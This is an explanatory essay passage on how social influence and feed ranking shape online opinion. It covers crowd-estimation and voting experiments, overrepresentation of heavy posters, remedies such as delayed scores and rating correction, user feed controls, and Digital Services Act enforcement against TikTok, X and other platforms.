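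The experiment also provides no evidence for the advice about "a few people", because every opposing majority had at least 100 members. The researchers set the total number of supposed voters between 150 and 200 and the smallest majority at 2 to 1.

### Do crowds lose accuracy when people see each other's answers?

A crowd's average estimate can be more accurate than most individual estimates because errors cancel out. *How Social Influence Can Undermine the Wisdom of Crowd Effect* (Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues, 2011) tested what happens when members see one another's estimates. The researchers asked 144 students in Zurich, in groups of 12, factual questions such as the length of Switzerland's border with Italy. Students answered each question five times and earned money for accuracy. Between answers, some saw the group's average, some saw every member's estimate, and some saw neither.

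Students who saw others' estimates moved closer together, but the group's collective error did not improve. They also became more confident.

This can mislead an observer. For example, four people estimate a quantity whose true value is 240, and answer 100, 150, 250 and 300, which average 200. After seeing that average, each moves most of the way toward it, to 180, 190, 210 and 220. The average is still 200, but the true value no longer lies within the range of answers. An observer who takes the agreement as a sign of reliability will be more wrong than before.

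In the same example, the four people's average individual error fell from 75 to 40, which is a reason to object to the word "undermine". Simon Farrell made this point about the Zurich data in a reply published the same year, arguing that individuals in the crowd benefited from social influence. Whether the influence did harm therefore depends on whether one cares about the crowd's members or about the person reading its answer.

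Later work also found cases in which the group average improves. Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, gave 1,360 online participants estimation tasks and varied whose estimates each person could see. Group estimates became more accurate when everyone had the same number of contacts. When everyone could see one central person's estimates, the group could become less accurate, depending on what that person believed.

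This is because people with accurate first answers tended to revise less. In the example, suppose the person at 250 knows the subject and keeps that answer, while the others move halfway toward 200. The answers become 150, 175, 250 and 250, and the average rises to about 206, closer to 240. If instead everyone sees only the answer of the person at 100 and moves halfway toward it, the average falls to 150.

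Exchanging estimates can make a group more accurate even when all its members support the same party. In *The Wisdom of Partisan Crowds* (2019), Becker, Porter and Centola had all-Democrat and all-Republican groups exchange estimates on politically charged factual questions. The groups became more accurate, and the two parties' answers moved closer together.

*The Crowd Classification Problem*, though, tested how people switch their answers to yes-or-no questions when others disagree, and found that exchanging votes tends to enlarge whichever side is already ahead, right or wrong. People can move a numerical estimate part of the way towards other people's estimates, but they can only keep or switch a vote. Likes, up-votes and purchases are closer to votes than to estimates, and a ranked feed makes a few popular posts far more visible than the rest, much like the person whom everybody could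 see. The favourable results therefore probably don't apply to most platforms, although none of these experiments used a real feed.

These studies also all used questions with a correct answer. On a question of values, copying makes the display a poorer record of what people thought before they saw it, rather than making their answers less accurate.

### Mistaking the loudest users for the majority

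People who never change their own opinion can still misjudge everyone else's, because a small share of users write most of what others read. The Pew Research Center found in 2019 that the most active 10% of American adults on Twitter wrote 80% of all tweets by American adults. For tweets that mentioned national politics, the busiest 10% accounted for 97%.

If 90 of 100 users post once a week and the other 10 post 36 times each, those ten write 360 of the 450 posts, or 80%. If all ten support a ban on something and 20 of the others do too, 30% of the users support the ban, but 84% of the posts come from supporters. This case is extreme because heavy posters rarely all agree, but it shows that an apparent majority can form without bots or false accounts. Donati and Song found a real example on Facebook, where most comments under a progressive post leaned conservative even in strongly Democratic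 areas.

*Americans Overestimate How Many Social Media Users Post Harmful Content* (Angela Lee, Neumann, Zaki and Hancock, 2025) found that Americans thought 43% of Reddit users had posted severely toxic comments, when only about 3% had. Participants who were told the real numbers felt better about the country and were less inclined to think it was in moral decline.

Correct figures about other people's opinions can also change attitudes. In *Correcting Inaccurate Metaperceptions Reduces Americans' Support for Partisan Violence*, Mernyk, Pink and colleagues (2022) showed people how few supporters of the other party favoured violence. Their own support for it fell, and the difference was still detectable about a month later, which is a long time in this literature. A platform could apply this by placing a representative poll beside a heated discussion. Doing so would cost little and remove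 no posts, but the evidence comes from surveys, and nobody knows whether users would read the poll.

### Ranking changes what creators produce

Ranking also affects the people who write posts. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that debates about whether feeds persuade readers overlook this effect. Ranked feeds reward some messages, writers learn which ones spread, and over time the range of material available to everyone changes. Ranking could therefore seriously affect public debate even if it changes individual opinions only slightly.

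Clementson presents an argument without new data, but others have evidence that authors learn from engagement. In *How Social Learning Amplifies Moral Outrage Expression in Online Social Networks*, Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues (2021) analyzed 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 Twitter users. Users who received more likes and shares than usual for expressing outrage tended to express more of it later. Politicians also learn from engagement. In 2021 the Wall Street Journal reported on internal Facebook documents about a 2018 change that gave more weight to comments and reshares. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had shifted its posts from half negative to 80% negative.

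That estimate comes from a party explaining its own conduct, and blaming an algorithm is convenient. Still, the mechanism doesn't depend on subtle psychology, since campaign staff watch their numbers and do more of what works.

The effect of the changed supply of content on beliefs is less certain. AdNews' *STUDY* (2026) reports a field experiment with more than 15,000 Facebook and Instagram users that cut content from untrustworthy sources by about 70% for three months. The cut had no measurable effect on belief in false claims, trust in mainstream media or polarization, even among those who had previously seen the most misinformation. In *The limited effects of social media use on misperceptions*, Garrett (2026) followed Americans through the 2020 election and the pandemic and found no significant link between using Facebook, Twitter, YouTube or Instagram and a decline in the ability to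 tell true claims from false ones.

Neither study tests the supply argument directly. Removing a post from one person's feed doesn't change what its author writes next, and the participants still lived among people with ordinary feeds. The results do make one version of the argument less plausible, namely that a larger supply of falsehood quickly gives readers false beliefs. A three-month test of individual users would miss a different harm, a coarser and angrier politics. Detecting that harm would require changing the ranking for whole communities, so that the change affected creators as well as readers.

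### Changing what the page shows, and when

The simplest remedy is to collect a user's judgement before showing anyone else's. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this and two related designs with AI advice. One design asked people to decide before seeing the AI's suggestion, another made them wait for it, and a third showed it only on request. Analysed together, the designs reduced how often people followed wrong suggestions, compared with showing the suggestion and an explanation immediately. Participants least liked the designs that did most to prevent this error, which is a problem for companies that rank designs by user satisfaction.

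The picture experiment suggests that a first judgement protects people from the crowd's influence mainly while it is fresh. A site could therefore show users their own earlier judgement next to the crowd's, since a similar reminder made people in the inkblot experiment less likely to change their answers. But the reminder would also make people more likely to keep bad first judgements, and prior commitment seems to make people discount opposing evidence. This remedy suits sites meant to collect honest ratings better than sites meant to help users learn from each other.

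The best evidence for hiding counts comes from the Music Lab experiment, where songs' success was more equal and more predictable when listeners couldn't see download counts. Elsewhere the results are weak. Hiding vote counts on Reddit posts and the names of likers on X made no detectable difference to what people selected or liked. When Instagram made like counts optional in 2021, its head, Adam Mosseri, said that hiding them had changed the experience less than the company expected. Counts seem to matter most when people have little other information, as with unknown songs.

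Sites can reduce this influence by waiting to show scores, because a single vote distorts early scores the most. Reddit has let moderators hide new comments' scores for a set period since 2013. If a site hides a comment's score until ten people have voted, and they split four to one in favour, the real score will be about 6, and a false up-vote will raise it to 7. Without the delay, a reader may see a score based on that false vote alone.

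Hiding a comment's score until it has ten votes would hide most scores permanently, because most comments get few votes. On the news site where Muchnik and colleagues planted votes, comments received about three votes each on average, so at most three in ten could have reached ten. Showing scores after a set time would eventually reveal them all, but some would still be based on a single vote.

**Correcting the ratings.** A site can also leave the display alone and adjust the data afterwards. Suppose Mira would have given a novel 3, but the page shows a prediction of 4 and she gives it 3.35, in line with the joke experiment. If the software knows that the display pulls ratings 35% of the way toward the displayed number, it can undo the pull:

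(3.35 − 0.35 × 4) / 0.65 = 3

Krishnan, Patel and colleagues (2014) tried a more flexible version in *A Methodology for Learning, Analyzing, and Mitigating Social Influence Bias in Recommender Systems*. On a website where Californians graded their state government, participants gave a grade, saw the median grade and could then change theirs. The researchers fitted a curve to the changes and inverted it, which removed about three quarters of the bias.

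Correcting for the average pull works for average ratings but can go badly wrong for individuals, some of whom barely followed the predictions in the joke experiment. If Mira ignores predictions and gives her true rating of 3, the formula will change it to 2.46. Dividing by 0.65 also increases the noise in her ratings by about half. A site that estimates the pull from people who changed their first answer needs a control group that saw no average, or it will count changes people would have made anyway as influence.

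Correction helps with the feedback loop, because the software then learns from something closer to people's taste. It does nothing for Mira's opinion.

**Changing the ranking** is a further option, and demoting hostile posts on X made users about two degrees warmer toward the opposing party.

### Giving users the controls

On 13 October 2026, Facebook began letting people tell its ranking system in plain language what they want to see. *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls* (Hutchinson, 2026) describes a chatbot prompt that adds or removes interests in both the main feed and Reels, Facebook's short videos. When a user marks a post as interesting or not, Facebook may ask what they liked or disliked about it. The company says recommendations change immediately.

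A statement of this kind is better evidence of what someone wants than a click is. Trattner (2026), in *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?*, gives the example of someone who reads about an illness for two weeks while a friend awaits test results. The friend turns out to be well, but the feed keeps showing articles about the illness. People may finish a video because they enjoy it, because it frightens them, or to check whether it is true, and watch time alone can't distinguish these reasons.

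The weakness is that Meta combines the instruction with its existing signals. If Mira asks for fewer political arguments and then replies angrily to the next one, the software has two conflicting signals, and she can't know which it will follow. Trattner wants an explicit removal to last for a stated period unless the user changes it.

Earlier controls have worked poorly. The Mozilla Foundation's *Does This Button Work?* (2022) studied YouTube's controls with 22,722 volunteers who installed a browser extension. It compared unwanted recommendations with those of a control group whose clicks sent YouTube no feedback.

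| YouTube control | Unwanted recommendations prevented |
|---|---|
| Not interested | 11% |
| Dislike | 12% |
| Remove from watch history | 29% |
| Don't recommend channel | 43% |

The European Commission reached a similar view of TikTok. Martin reports that tapping "not interested" stops working after a while and that refreshing the feed helps only briefly.

Even an effective control has no effect on people who never use it. RTTNews reported in December 2025, when Instagram launched a similar feature, that users have rarely adjusted manual controls and that Meta sees the feature mainly as reassurance. Defaults matter more than manual controls. Most participants in the X experiment by Gauthier and colleagues had been using the default ranked feed, although YouGov's *Frequent social media users are more likely to prefer the algorithm* reports that Americans prefer chronological feeds to algorithmic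 ones by 46% to 26%. Real preference explains some of this mismatch, since the heaviest social media users prefer algorithmic feeds by 44% to 38%.

Trattner proposes tests of whether controls work as promised, such as checking whether an excluded topic returns early, but notes that passing these tests would not prove that the controls reduce polarization. Topic controls also leave like counts and comments in place, so they can't do much about conformity.

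### What the Digital Services Act requires

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online platforms, does not ban ranking by engagement. It places heavier duties on larger services, and the heaviest on "very large" platforms and search engines, which have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

| Articles | Who must comply | What they must do |
|---|---|---|
| 27 | Online platforms, except micro and small firms | Explain the main parameters of their recommender systems and how users can influence them, and make any choice between rankings easy to reach |
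| 34 and 35 | Very large platforms and search engines | Assess the risks of their services at least once a year, including risks to elections, public debate and free expression, and reduce them |
| 38 | Very large platforms and search engines | Offer at least one version of each recommender system that does not rely on profiling |

Explanations under Article 27 have limits. Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system* explains that many models work together to rank the feed, and that the models and their signals "change frequently". This tells Mira little about why she saw a particular post.

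Article 38 concerns profiling, the automated use of personal data to predict someone's interests or behaviour, so either a chronological feed or a list of the most popular items satisfies it. TikTok chose something close to the latter in 2023, when it announced that Europeans who turned personalisation off would see popular videos from their area and around the world. Such a feed removes the influence of personalisation but strengthens the influence of popularity, because every user sees the same popular items, as visitors to a Music Lab world did.

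A user's choice to opt out of a profiled feed also has to last. In October 2025, after the digital rights group Bits of Freedom sued, an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to stop switching Dutch Facebook and Instagram users back to the profiled feed after they had opted out.

### Enforcement up to late 2026

The Commission's largest cases have had little to do with opinions. It fined X €120 million in late 2025 for breaking transparency rules. In July 2026 the EU accepted the company's proposed remedies (Boursorama, *L'UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l'amende prononcée fin 2025*, 2026). The same month, the Commission fined the shopping site AliExpress €550 million over illegal products (Chávarri, *La Comisión Europea multa con 550 millones a AliExpress*, 2026).

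The €200 million fine on Temu, another shopping site, was more directly related to recommender systems. *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement* (Sarah K, 2026), a review for the campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate, explains that Temu had relied on general information about online shopping instead of properly examining its own service, including whether its recommender system amplified illegal products. The same principle would apply to a social network that assessed its effect on elections by citing research on feeds other than its own.

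On 6 November 2026 the European Commission challenged TikTok's practice of ranking videos by engagement. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach* states that the more users interact with one kind of content, the more of it TikTok recommends, and that this can harm them when the subject is sadness, isolation or body image. Martin reports that officials called this, to their knowledge, the first enforcement action of its kind anywhere. Investigators deliberately examined about 20,000 videos that were legal and complied with TikTok's rules, because they thought the harm came from repetition. The Commission wants TikTok to rely on what users say they want instead of signals such as viewing time.

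This resembles the drift that opinion models produce through many small steps, except that mood shifts instead of political opinion. The case may therefore become a precedent for political feeds, but that would require different evidence. The Commission consulted psychologists and psychiatrists about mental health, and it has no comparable expert evidence that repeated political videos harm voters.

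In December 2024, after Romania annulled the first round of its presidential election, the European Commission began proceedings over how TikTok handled election risks, including those from its recommender system. In January 2026, it widened its investigation of X to cover the company's recommender systems.

After the European Commission issues preliminary findings under the Digital Services Act, the company can inspect the Commission's file and reply. Only a final decision can lead to a fine, of at most 6% of worldwide annual turnover, according to the Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), which concerns scam advertisements. In July 2026 the Commission also issued preliminary findings against Instagram and Facebook over features including personalised recommendations, according to MediaPost's *EU Commission* (2026). The German digital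 rights group Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie counts five preliminary findings against TikTok and complains that far-reaching consequences have yet to follow (*EU-Kommission entdeckt bei TikTok das Kaninchenloch*, 2026).

### Other laws

Laws on false signals are clearer than laws on ranking. EU consumer law prohibits traders from submitting or commissioning fake reviews and endorsements to promote products. In the United States, a Federal Trade Commission rule that took effect in October 2024 bans fake reviews and the sale of fake followers or views for commercial purposes. China's 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms prohibit false likes and manipulated rankings, and require services to let users turn off personalised recommendations. These bans on false signals don't cover genuine votes influenced by earlier votes, or accurate counts timed to influence users.

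Article 28 of the DSA already obliges platforms to protect minors, and in July 2025 the Commission published voluntary guidelines on how to do so (Galissaire, 2026, *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU’s Digital Rulebook?*). The guidelines recommend complete and permanent feed resets, and user feedback that has lasting effects. The KIDS Act, proposed in September 2026, would go further and forbid platforms to rely solely on engagement signals when they recommend content to children. It still needs the support of the European Parliament and member states (Smalley, 2026, *European Commission set to push social media restrictions, safety requirements into law*).

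Because of the word "solely", a platform might comply even if it gave a child's stated interests only a small weight and viewing time a large one. Adults would have to wait for the Digital Fairness Act, a consumer law the Commission is still preparing, which may cover unfair personalisation.

### Objections on free expression and cost

Ranking is partly an editorial act, and governments that regulate it may end up influencing which lawful speech people hear. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a US Supreme Court majority treated a platform's choices about what to include in a feed as protected expression. The Court left open how that protection applies to feeds that respond only to users' behaviour, the kind at issue in the TikTok case. In September 2026, the US government joined Elon Musk's attempt to overturn the EU's fine on X, according to Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital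 Transparency Case*.

Commission officials stress that the TikTok case isn't about removing content, which answers part of the objection. But publishing a video has little value if it no longer reaches anyone, and a rule that demotes sad videos could also demote honest accounts of depression that some viewers find comforting. The risk is larger for politics, where somebody has to decide which posts are hostile or divisive.

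Delaying a vote count, asking users for their own judgement before they see other people's, or publishing a representative poll favours no opinion. A lasting opt-out leaves the decision to the user. Demoting posts by content, as in the X reranking experiment, requires a definition of what to demote, which a government or company could later stretch. Content-neutral remedies are also easier to reverse if they fail, so it makes sense to try them all first.

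The other objection is that measures to reduce this influence have drawbacks, some of them for users. In the 2020 experiment on Facebook and Instagram, chronological feeds contained more untrustworthy content. *The Value of Personal Data in Internet Commerce* (Sun, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with 555,800 customers of the Chinese shopping site Alibaba. When the site stopped using personal data to choose homepage recommendations, clicks on them fell by about three quarters. Many of the lost clicks would have led customers to things they wanted.

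Hiding social signals also takes information away from users. When YouTube hid public dislike counts in 2021, it said that doing so had reduced coordinated attacks on creators in an experiment. Viewers complained that they could no longer spot a bad repair tutorial before watching it. Both were probably right, and a site can reasonably show dislike counts on tutorials but hide them on political speeches.

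Companies bear the rest of the cost, though the DSA exempts the smallest ones. Large companies lose advertising revenue when people scroll less, which gives them a reason to oppose even remedies that users would like. This incentive is also a reason to be cautious about a company's tests of its own controls, unless outside researchers can repeat them.
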